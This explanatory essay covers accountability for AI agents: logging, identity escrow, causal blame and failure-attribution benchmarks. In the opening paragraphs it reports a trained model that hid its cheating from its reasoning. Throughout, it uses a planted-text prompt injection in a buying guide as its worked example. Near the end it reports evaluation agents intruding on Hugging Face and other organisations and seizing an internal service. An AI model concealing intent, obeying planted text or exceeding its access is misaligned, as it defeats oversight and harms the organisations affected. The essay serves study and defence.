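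Training can make a model's reasoning even less reliable. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised it enough, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed it. A company that trains its agents to produce reassuring explanations could therefore make those explanations weaker evidence of why the agents acted.

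The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give investigators leads. In the AISI test, GPT-6 Astra noted that an approval was probably automated, so a reader can tell that this information had entered the model's reasoning before it acted. If the sub-agent had written "the buying guide says every laptop needs a service plan", an investigator would know which saved page to read first. The log should label the reasoning as the model's statement and keep it apart from facts that other software recorded, such as the price and the time of the order.

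### Traces are easier to find than remedies

Even reliable records are of limited use if the people affected can't use them to challenge what an agent did. Shi and DiFranzo also looked for a way for people to make such challenges in their audit of 63 public documents, which found few clear checkpoints. Of the documents, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher recorded whether each document clearly showed certain functions. A function counted only if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to understand its role.

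| Function | Clearly shown | Partly shown | Unclear | Absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before consequential acts | 6 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 | 36 | 20 | 3 |
| Recovery from a harmful act | 2 | 38 | 20 | 3 |
| A route to challenge an act | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

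The criteria for the last two rows were fairly strict. An agent that only retried a failed task didn't count as having a recovery function, and a feedback form didn't count as a clear route to challenge an act unless the document also described a review. The only document that met the second criterion was about designing AI systems that people can contest, and it didn't describe a working agent.

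The method exaggerates part of the difference. The sample included only documents that described at least one mechanism through which an agent acts, which helps explain why tools were easy to find. Research papers also have more reason to explain a new tool than a complaints process. But the pattern was similar among the 17 other documents, where 9 clearly showed traces and only 1 showed a way to challenge an act. No second researcher coded the documents independently, which matters most for the many borderline cases marked "partly shown".

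As with the checkpoints, the audit can't rule out unpublished complaint processes. More usefully, Shi and DiFranzo argue that a trace designed for developers may not help anyone else. Suppose the agent had given the supplier an employee's home address for delivery. The employee might not know that an agent was involved, and couldn't search the office's logs to find out.

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential act an identifier that an affected person can quote, along with the name of the complaints reviewer and the available remedies. For the laptop order, the office could put entry number 61-2 and a contact address on the order confirmation. Supplier A could then ask about that order without receiving the whole log. Whether the supplier should be allowed to see anything else is a separate question about privacy.

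### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers.

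These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems that had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The current dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
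|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Employment, education, credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that only buys office laptops probably isn't high-risk, so the office would usually have to decide for itself what to record. An agent that helps choose whom to hire could fall under Annex III.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require tamper-evident logs or a record of who authorised each act. A log could therefore meet the article's general requirements but lack the information needed to settle a dispute about authority. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 12 does require logs to identify the people who verified the results.

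Six months may also be too short. If a laptop has a two-year guarantee and breaks after 18 months, the office may need to prove what its agent bought and on what terms. It should keep the order, the grant and the supplier's receipt for at least as long as the guarantee lasts. It may be able to delete the agent's reasoning and unrelated saved pages much earlier, unless someone has already disputed the order.

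## Preserving attribution without central surveillance

A single national register could settle most disputes over whose agent did what. If it listed every agent with its owner's name and logged every act, Supplier A could look up order A-7731 and find the office within minutes. But whoever ran the register could also see what the office pays each supplier, or guess a woman's illness from the medicines her agent reorders. A hacker who got into the register would learn the same things about everyone.

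Private companies already hold parts of such a register. Companies that sell identity systems for agents generally treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, as He and colleagues found. These companies tie each agent to a verified person or organisation and let the operator watch what the agent does. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), sent to NIST in April 2026, the identity software company SpruceID asks for lasting agent identities that can be traced to a legal person, and for logs of every action. SpruceID also promotes credentials that a shop can check without the issuer learning about the visit, so a vendor can want both full logs and some privacy.

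He and colleagues argue that linking an agent to a person and disclosing that person's identity are separate steps. A system can create the link in advance and reveal it only when there is a legal reason.

### Which acts leave a trace

A designer has to decide which acts will lead to the link before deciding who may open it. He et al. call this set of acts the accountability surface, which contains every act for which the identity system keeps a verified record tying it to an agent.

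Suppose the office's agent connects to Supplier A once on Monday morning and makes 40 calls. It reads 38 product pages, checks a delivery date and places an order.

| What leaves a trace | Verified records | What they prove in a dispute | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each session | 1 | This agent connected on Monday | When the agent visits |
| Each call | 40 | This agent placed this order | Every page it read, and when |
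| Each message | 40 or more | This agent sent these exact words | The whole exchange |

Finer traces make better evidence, but they also let the supplier link more of the agent's acts to the same source (linkability). The supplier's ordinary server logs may fill some of the gaps left by coarser traces, but they are weaker evidence.

The office and the supplier need strong evidence of the order but not of the 38 pages. It would therefore be sensible to require attribution for calls that spend money or change a record, but not for reading. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe comes close to this, because it creates a record for each call only at services that require one. Checking each call also speeds up revocation, because a revoked agent fails at its next checked call instead of continuing until the session ends.

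How often an agent leaves a trace matters less if it uses a different identifier at each service. In the Chinese system, an agent has one public address everywhere, so Suppliers A and B could pool their records and build a profile of it. The profile would contain no name, but the agent's behaviour might reveal whom it acts for. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that books one household's appointments, and concede that no identity system can prevent this kind of identification.

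### Local records and separate pseudonyms

The simplest arrangement is for each party to keep its own records. The office keeps its grant and its log, and Supplier A keeps the order, so neither has the full set. A court can compel either of them to hand over the relevant entries. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes an outside audit in which the auditor receives only hashed summaries of each check, and so holds no personal data.

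Local records are enough for the laptop order because the supplier has the office's name on its account. They are not enough when the affected organization doesn't know whose agent it is dealing with. Hugging Face had good records of the July attack but did not know whom to ask about it, and a court order has to be addressed to someone.

A pairwise pseudonym is an identifier for a person that differs for each service. The office could compute its pseudonyms from one secret with the keyed hash used in macaroons:

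```
at Supplier A:  HMAC(office's secret, "Supplier A")
at Supplier B:  HMAC(office's secret, "Supplier B")
```

Supplier A sees the same value each time, so it can recognise a returning customer. The two suppliers can't match their values because neither has the secret. They can still match customers by delivery address or payment card, which most purchases of physical goods reveal.

Payments can undo the separation even when nothing needs delivering. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a new blockchain address for every transaction, so that observers can't connect the payments by address. But when the owner later moves the money back into one vault, the transfers link the addresses. The system groups, shuffles and delays those transfers, which makes the addresses harder to link but still possible to link.

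### Proving that an order is within the grant

Unlike a pseudonym, an anonymous credential gives Supplier A reason to believe that someone stands behind it. An issuer checks the office once and signs a credential, and the office can later prove that it holds a valid one without showing it. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a well-known scheme of this kind in 2001. Even if the issuer and the supplier share their records, they can't tell which holder produced a proof.

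The method behind it is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, apply such proofs to single requests. The verifier sees an identifier for the agent, hashes of the request and its context, the version of the policy, a one-time number and a time. The agent's key, the full request and the facts on which the policy depends stay private. The proof has to establish four things together:

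1. The agent holds the secret key behind the identifier. Otherwise another agent could reuse the proof.
2. The hash matches this request. Otherwise a proof for one order could serve for another.
3. The hash of the context matches the actual circumstances.
4. The request satisfies the policy.

Suppose the office has spent €2,980 of its €4,500 and wants another laptop for €1,200. A seller who knew that €1,520 was left might try to sell a dearer machine. The agent could instead prove that

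amount already spent + €1,200 ≤ total cap

and keep both the amount spent and the cap secret. Supplier A has to see the order it is filling, but it doesn't have to see the office's budget.

The mathematics doesn't establish whether €2,980 is the right figure, so a party the supplier trusts has to sign the balance first. The prototype also leaves out the check on context. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a proof of authorisation covers only the request, not what the software does next, and they treat that gap as a central open problem. An agent that shows the same identifier with each proof also remains linkable.

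The larger difficulty for accountability is that a perfect proof may not identify anyone. If the office never pays, Supplier A knows only that an unnamed customer had permission to order.

### Signatures that somebody can open

Group signatures add the missing way to identify a signer. If 500 offices join a purchasing association, the association can publish one public key for the whole group and help each office set up its own signing key. Supplier A can then verify that a member signed an order but can't tell which member. A designated opener holds another key that reveals the signer. This is a form of identity escrow, in which named custodians can reveal a hidden identity under set conditions.

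The supplier now has somewhere to take a complaint. However, the mathematics allows the opener to unmask any member at any time, whether for a court case or out of curiosity about a competitor.

Threshold escrow divides the opener's power among several custodians. A small example shows how two people out of three can share a secret. Let the secret be 7, and draw the line

y = 7 + 4x

The secret 7 can be split among three custodians by giving them the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19), one each. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the secret where x = 0. A single point fits a line for every possible secret, so one custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. A parabola would require all three custodians, because it takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. They can also let each custodian compute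 part of the answer separately, so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

In 2006, Stefan Köpsell and colleagues proposed a design for anonymous communication. According to He and colleagues, it revealed the user's identity only to the law enforcement agency and was the closest earlier match to their own system.

### Money instead of a name

Some victims want to be paid and don't care by whom. The office could place €5,000 with a deposit service, and its agent could show suppliers a credential confirming the deposit. If Supplier A had a valid claim, the service would pay it without revealing the office's name. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) want collateral committed before an agent acts, because on a fast financial market one bad decision can empty a fund before any dispute process begins.

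Somebody still has to decide whether a claim is valid. The service also has to reserve part of the deposit for each purchase, as the office does with its budget. A fraudster who expects to steal €50,000 would accept losing the deposit. Insurance can cover larger losses, but an insurer will usually want to know who its customer is, and it then holds identities in which it has a commercial interest.

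| Arrangement | What Supplier A learns | Who can name the office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local records | What the office tells it | The office and anyone it told | Nobody to ask about a stranger's agent |
| Pairwise pseudonym | That a customer has returned | Whoever holds the secret | Delivery and payment details |
| Anonymous credential | That an issuer vetted the customer | Nobody, unless the design adds an opener | No route to a remedy |
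| Group signature | That a member signed | The opener | The opener can look at will |
| Split escrow | That the agent has a verified principal | An authority that obtains both halves | One government may control both |
| Threshold escrow | The same | Enough custodians acting together | The custodians may answer to one government |
| Deposit or insurance | That money is available | Perhaps the insurer | Large losses, and harms that money can't repair |

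The office needs little of this for the order itself, because its name will be on the invoice. It might use a pseudonym while comparing prices, so that Supplier A doesn't recognise a regular customer in a hurry. Escrow is for dealings between strangers, when a private person has good reason to hide her name but the other side reasonably wants a remedy.

### How the Chinese system links an agent to a person

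China has built a split escrow at national scale, which He and colleagues describe. The first author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for public bodies that run the system or supply its company records. Outsiders can't reproduce or inspect the system, so readers have to take the technical account on trust, though it is most convincing where He and colleagues admit weaknesses.

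A person links an agent to herself in four steps:

1. She opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency.
2. The application sends her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, which verifies her identity with checks that include a face scan.
3. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but not her name. The number is a pairwise pseudonym, so SIC always gets the same one for her and any other service gets a different one. SIC then issues her a digital identifier.
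4. She installs SIC's connector on her own device or cloud account. Her agent has a private key and a public key. SIC registers the public key and issues a credential that links it to her identifier.

An individual verifies her identity once and repeats only the registration for each new agent. SIC confirms a company's identity through the state's business register instead of the police service. He and colleagues concentrate on individuals, whose identities are more private than a company's registration.

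After the binding, each agency holds half of the link:

```
ministry:  reference 58Q → real name
SIC:       reference 58Q → her identifier → agent's public key → agent's address
```

No credential contains the reference. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address but holds neither half.

When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, the connector creates a new proof that a verified principal is responsible for the agent. The service checks the proof and keeps the record without receiving the principal's name. The agent can also sign its messages with its private key.

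The split comes from the ministry's existing service for people. Its rules, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025 and give users a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 explains in *什么是网号、网证？* (2026) that a platform may not demand the real details of someone who registers this way unless a law requires it or the user agrees. An earlier blockchain scheme was similarly meant to leave identifying information only with the government, according to South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*. All of these designs protect people from companies much better than from the state.

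### From the agent to the name

A trace has three steps:

1. The victim takes the service's record to the police or a court and persuades them to act.
2. The legal authority requires SIC to hand over the reference for that agent.
3. It then requires the ministry to match the reference to a name.

Only the authority ever holds both halves. SIC's database lists agents and the ministry's lists names, so a thief or curious employee with access to just one can't match agents to names. A single database would let them do so even if it had strict access rules, so the split is an improvement.

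The separation offers less protection against the authorities themselves. No software blocks an improper demand, and He and colleagues say that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. The separation may also be weaker than it looks. Law enforcement can request a trace, and the police ministry runs the service that holds the names. If the ministry's own officers investigate, SIC is the only outside body they have to approach.

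Because a person's reference never changes, SIC can also use its half to gather all her agents into one profile, which a single demand would link to her name. Giving each agent a different reference would prevent this but would make it harder to revoke or trace several agents at once.

A sub-agent that uses its parent's connector inherits the parent's key and credential without being registered separately, so several sub-agents can share one key. The shared key hides which of them acted and lets a service link their calls. The office could give each agent its own connector and registration, or rely on its own log to tell the agents apart.

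SIC can also block all of a person's agents at their next checked call without learning who she is. The rules allow this only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but again no technical control enforces them. He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify or how a blocked person could appeal. These are serious gaps, because a wrongful block could stop a person's agent from paying her rent.

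In July 2026, the system was complete and in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. It is unclear whether it launched on schedule. He and his colleagues have promised to report how often authorities use the trace, as far as government data rules allow. They have also committed not to treat zero uses as success, since that could mean that few people use the system.

### The European alternative

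Under a 2024 regulation, European Union member states must offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that stores official credentials and lets the user decide which details to show. A user can prove, for example, that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. The wallet was designed for people and organisations and has no built-in way to bind an AI agent to its owner.

| | Chinese agent system | EU wallet |
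|---|---|---|
| Who controls disclosure | The state, through two agencies | The user |
| What a shop sees | Proof of a verified principal | Whatever the user agrees to show |
| How a victim gets a name | Through a legal authority | From what the user disclosed, or by ordinary investigation |
| Main risk | A state that compels both agencies | A user who discloses nothing, or an issuer that tracks her |

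He and colleagues see three problems with the wallet for agents. Users can choose to disclose nothing, nobody can approve every disclosure for an agent that may make thousands of decisions, and no built-in mechanism gives lawful access when a user refuses to cooperate. The first problem is less serious than it sounds, because a shop can refuse to ship €3,600 of laptops to a customer who discloses nothing. For the second, a user could set a standing rule for her agent, such as "show a name for orders over €500". The third matters more, especially when a fraud comes to light months later.

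They also find a gap between the wallet's law and its technology. The regulation bars issuers from obtaining data that would let them track what users do, unless the user authorises it. But in the credential formats of the current design, the issuer's signature stays the same each time the user shows the credential. An issuer that saw a shop's copy, for example by colluding with the shop, could recognise its own signature and identify the user. Issuing a batch of single-use credentials would stop two shops from matching their copies, but the issuer could still identify the user by keeping a list of the batch. An anonymous credential of the kind Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed would close this gap.

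He and colleagues argue that the choice between escrow and self-held credentials depends on whom people have more reason to fear. If the main danger is companies that exploit personal data, escrow is better because companies never receive the person's name. If it's the state, people should hold their own credentials. In either case, they say nobody should deploy escrow where courts can't credibly restrain the tracing authority. They apply this test to China but decline to give a verdict, because they say it needs a legal analysis they aren't qualified to make. That is candid, but it leaves the most important question about their system unanswered.

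They also expect national borders to limit the tracing of agents. A country with strong courts should refuse trace requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the standards of the country receiving it. If an agent registered in China cheated Supplier A in Europe, the supplier would probably need help from both legal systems, and it might never get that help over a few laptops.

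### What extra custodians add

To see why designers split escrow, suppose each custodian independently has a 5% chance of failing over some period, through theft, bribery or carelessness.

```
one custodian:  0.05                                          = 5%
two of two:     0.05 × 0.05                                   = 0.25%
three of five:  10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%
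```

The terms in the last line cover the cases where exactly three, exactly four and all five custodians fail. The 10 is the number of ways to pick three custodians out of five.

The same figures can describe custodians who are unreachable when a court needs them. If each has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, a lawful trace that requires both of two custodians fails 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. A trace that requires three of five fails only when at least three are unreachable, which is again about 0.12% of the time. He and colleagues list the availability of enough custodians among the drawbacks of threshold escrow, but on these assumptions requiring three of five is much more reliable than requiring both of two. The main drawback is having to manage keys across five institutions for a whole country.

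Everything here depends on independence, and a single government can remove it. If it may order every custodian to cooperate, it needs one decision and not three separate failures. Let s be the chance that it makes such an order improperly, and p the result from the calculation above. The total risk is then

s + (1 − s) × p

With s at 2%, the risk is 6.9% for one custodian, 2.2% for two of two and 2.1% for three of five. Going from two custodians to five now barely reduces the risk. If the government has decided to abuse the system, s is 1 and every arrangement fails. A flaw in software that all the custodians share would have the same effect.

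He and his colleagues accept that threshold escrow resists abuse better than their own design, but they doubt that it would escape this problem, because in practice a state would appoint the custodians. They say they used the two-agency split because the police service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding it. The split does leave a paper trail in two places. Custodians in different countries would be more independent, but one of them could block a lawful trace or come under pressure from a foreign government.

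### Legal limits on looking

No arrangement of keys can restrain a government that commands all the custodians, so the law has to limit when anyone may open the link. A good warrant would name one agent, a period and a suspected wrong, and a judge would approve it first. Each custodian should check the warrant independently and refuse if it is defective. For the laptop order, a warrant could cover the agent's dealings with Supplier A on Monday but not its visits to a pharmacy.

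Limits on retention also protect people, because nobody can demand a record that no longer exists. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, which had required telephone and internet companies to keep data about everyone's communications for six months to two years. Among other faults, the court found that the directive covered people with no link to serious crime and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first. A law that made every service keep records of every agent's calls would invite the same objection. But deleting records too early prevents attribution, so the record linking an agent to its principal should be kept for as long as someone can bring a claim.

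Purpose limits restrict what people may do with records they properly hold. China's separate rules for a blockchain-based digital identity take effect on 1 March 2027. They bar services from using login and verification data for profiling or targeted marketing, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (*內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請*, 2026). Services also may not link the identifier to a user's other account data unless necessary. But the bodies that verify identities must keep a full record of the process for regulators and auditors, so here too the rules restrain companies more than the state.

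A person who is told about a trace can challenge it. In the Chinese agent system, nobody tells the person when a legal proceeding reveals her name. SIC couldn't tell her, because it doesn't know who she is. The authority that ordered the trace could, and a law could require it to once telling her would no longer endanger the investigation.

Outside oversight is harder to arrange, because an auditor who could read both agencies' full logs would hold both halves of every trace. He and colleagues suggest regular reviews, published totals, and an independent body with the power to demand and compare the logs. The auditor may not need the names. If each request carried a case number, SIC and the ministry could send only the case numbers and dates. If SIC reported 40 cases and the ministry 45, the auditor could ask about the five extra cases without learning which agents or people were involved.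 This wouldn't reveal a trace that both agencies left out of their logs.

### The case against escrow, and the replies

The best-known criticism comes from an older argument about encryption. Harold Abelson and other leading computer scientists warned in 1997, and again in *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, against systems that give governments special access to encrypted data. According to a summary by He and colleagues, Abelson's group argued that such access creates a valuable target for attackers, adds dangerous complexity and sets a precedent for other governments.

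Splitting the identity link between two agencies answers much of the concern about a single target, since neither database is enough alone. He and colleagues claim only a partial answer to the concern about complexity, because their design separates institutions and adds no new cryptography, and they have no technical answer to the concern about precedent. The escrow also hides names, not messages. A thief with a stolen decryption key could read private conversations, but a thief with both halves of the identity link would still need the services' records to learn what an agent had done. The harm would be smaller but still serious, because the services hold many such records.

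Function creep is the gradual extension of a power beyond its original purpose. A trace meant for serious fraud could spread to unpaid fines or routine monitoring of critics. Nobody in China has to bind an agent through the SIC system yet, but related schemes are growing. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that organisers of a Beijing conference in July 2026 issued more than 2,000 traceable identity codes to agents under new national standards. In November, the industry ministry told makers of phones and other devices that preinstalled agents should carry such a code, according to *工信部为智能体终端立规*, from the Chinese technology site 天极网.

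These codes belong to a separate scheme, and a code for an agent needn't lead to a person. China's current five-year plan calls for agent identity standards but does not yet specify how anyone will verify an agent's identity or its authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. Still, a voluntary system can become hard to refuse once enough services require it. He and colleagues admit that the pressure to bind will grow in this way, and that a law making binding compulsory would require a fresh assessment. They also give the harshest reading of their design, that it is "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that the design is defensible only where something credibly restrains the tracing authority.

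Fraudsters can defeat any system that only traces an agent to a name by paying or coercing real people, known as front men, to register agents. Requiring a new face scan for every agent would slow front men down, but it would inconvenience honest users somewhat. SIC could also limit the number of agents per person, because the unchanging reference that threatens privacy lets it count each person's agents. A gang with enough recruits could still get around any limit.

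Anonymity can also protect people whose conduct is bad but not worth a court case. Suppose somebody's agents keep ordering laptops from Supplier A and cancelling at the last minute. In the Chinese system, the supplier can block one agent, but the owner can register another without the supplier knowing that it belongs to the same person. As He and colleagues concede, their design weakens bans and reputations in this way. SIC could block all the owner's agents, but only at a government agency's request, which is far too drastic a response to cancelled orders.

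Pairwise pseudonyms are a better answer. If a trusted issuer gave each person one fixed pseudonym per supplier, and all her agents had to use it there, Supplier A could refuse her next agent without learning her name. Supplier B would see a different pseudonym and couldn't copy the ban. She would lose some privacy, because Supplier A could connect all her agents' visits, but a supplier that knows its customers by name can already do that.

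## Tracing a harmful outcome back to its causes

Suppose the office's log and Supplier A's receipts agree that the sub-agent read a buying guide with planted text in it and then ordered three service plans. The finance department still doesn't know whether the text caused the purchase, or how much the manager's loose limits contributed. An investigation would normally go in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. The office stops automatic deletion, copies the log and the saved pages, and asks the supplier and the agent's provider to keep their own records.
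2. Identify the agent that placed the orders.
3. Rebuild the delegation chain from that agent back to the manager, with the limits at each hand-over.
4. Test what would have happened otherwise.
5. Apportion the outcome among the people and components that contributed to it.

Preservation comes first because repairs often destroy evidence, and a provider may retire the model version that the fourth step needs.

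For that step, investigators could repeat the purchase in a simulation, 20 times with the guide as the sub-agent found it and 20 times without the planted text, because a model's response varies between runs. Suppose the sub-agent adds plans in 16 runs with the text and in 1 run without it. Out of 100 purchases with the text, about 80 would include plans, and at most 5 of those would have included them without it. The chance that the text made the difference in the real purchase is therefore at least 75 in 80, or about 94%. Twenty runs give only rough rates, and the simulation has to match Monday's conditions.

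### "But for" causes, and where the test fails

Lawyers call something a "but for" cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The planted text very probably qualifies. So does the missing rule about other items, because a gateway that enforced such a rule would have stopped the orders. But the breakdown of the old laptops also qualifies, and nobody would blame that. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal. Laptops often break, but buying guides rarely contain commands for software, so people single out the guide.

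The test has the opposite problem when causes overlap. Suppose Supplier A's offer page also contained planted text, and either page was enough to mislead the sub-agent. Removing only one page would not have prevented the purchase, so by the "but for" test neither page caused it, which is absurd. Failed safeguards can overlap in the same way. Suppose one program flags extra items and another holds flagged orders. If both were switched off, whoever ran each program can truthfully say that switching on that program alone would not have prevented the loss.

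Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a factor instead counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The guide and the loose grant were sufficient together, but the grant alone was not. The same holds for the offer page, so both pages count as causes. Halpern compares this test with a definition he developed with Judea Pearl. Their definition uses equations to describe the situation and check whether changes elsewhere would make the outcome depend on the factor.

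### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the number of those changes into a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this factor. An ordinary "but for" cause needs no other changes, so k = 0 and it scores 1. Each of the two planted pages scores 1/2, because the purchase depends on one page only after somebody cleans the other. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

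Suppose the office has three checking agents, and an order goes through if at least two approve it.

| Vote | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each approver | Score of the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1, since one other approval must become a refusal | 1/2 | No refuser |
| 2–1 | 0, since either approver could have stopped the order | 1 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern illustrate their measure of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any single vote can decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1.

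Adding checkers therefore lowers everybody's score. With 101 checkers and a unanimous vote, each scores only 1/51. But if they all run on the same model and the same text misleads them all, the office is no better protected. An investigator who treats the shared model as one factor may find that replacing it would have changed enough votes to stop the order, which gives the model a score of 1. The result depends on what the investigator counts as a single factor, which the formula doesn't specify.

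### Why the score is not blame

The scores total 1.5 after the 3–0 vote and 2 after the 2–1 vote, rather than 1, so they don't determine how to divide the €870. They also don't account for what anyone knew, so a checker who saw the service plan gets the same score as one who received only a total of €1,490.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believed. Suppose one of the three checkers is a human reviewer who expects the other two to approve. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the order contains an unwanted plan. If it does, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, and if it doesn't, her degree of responsibility is 0. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. If the order listed the plan clearly, she should have been nearly certain it was there. Using that probability instead raises her degree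 of blame to about 0.5. Whoever assesses her blame still has to decide whether to use what she believed or what she should have believed.

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score resembles the way people judge members of a group. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged members of a team that counted triangles. The score predicted these judgements better than either a simple counterfactual rule or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the right number. It is therefore a reasonable description of people's intuitions, but those intuitions can be unfair.

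### Software that looks for the faulty step

A person can investigate one purchase by hand, but a run with many agents may be too long for that. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the fault instead. Their Who&When benchmark contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and each log is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

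According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark has 184 logs, 126 from software-generated systems and 58 from a human-designed system. One of the original methods has a model judge the log step by step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared that method with its own, using Claude Opus 5 for both.

| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Hand-designed system: agent | Hand-designed system: step |
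|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Adaptive influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The 55.2% beat the previous best of 51.6% for the generated systems. The old method now does far better than 14.2%, so much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. On the hand-designed system, the newer method did only slightly better than the old one, finding the right step in 17 of 58 logs compared with 15. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, tied for the best step result there and identified the right agent more often, in 72.4% of the logs.

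A guess close to the labelled step can still help an investigator decide where to start reading. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, also reports scores that accept guesses within a fixed distance of that step. In *DeFA*'s (2026) tests on all the Who&When logs, the step-by-step method's best exact score was 27.2%, but it came within three steps 60.9% of the time. In a ten-step log, though, a window of three steps either way covers most of the steps.

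*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) raises the more serious problem that, if the labelled mistakes tend to occur at similar positions, a program can score well by always guessing that position, without understanding the log. The paper therefore reports how much better a method does than such a guess. It also cites work arguing that it often makes no sense to ask for a single decisive step, as with the two planted pages.

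Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, avoids disputed labels by creating the failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers collected 12,326 failures by inserting one controlled error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. Each inserted error is a "but for" cause by design, which makes the labels much more reliable. But the method discards any run that still succeeded because another agent corrected the error, and it starts from runs in which nothing else had gone wrong. Real failures often have several causes, so a high score on this benchmark may not predict good performance on them.

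These tools are useful for repairs, but even the best method in the Who&When results above identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the logs, which is too unreliable for deciding who should pay. The benchmarks also don't cover cases where agents have falsified the log.

### Three incidents from 2026

In three incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered or misused other organisations' systems. People took between nine days and four months to trace each incident to OpenAI.

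| Affected party | Main activity | Link to OpenAI | Days between | What produced the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 11 May | 11 September | 123 | Outside researchers |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 | OpenAI's review of old runs |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 | Credentials that both companies recognised |

### Hugging Face: matching the credentials

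Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion first, through automated monitoring of its own systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could describe the attack but didn't know which model was behind it. Commercial AI models refused to analyse its log of more than 17,000 actions because the log contained attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The investigators recovered these actions from logs that the attacking agent had left on an outside computer, and matched them with Hugging Face's records.

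OpenAI had seen warning signs before the attack. According to its technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an evaluation called ExploitGym, whose agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It took the service offline and preserved its storage, but resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

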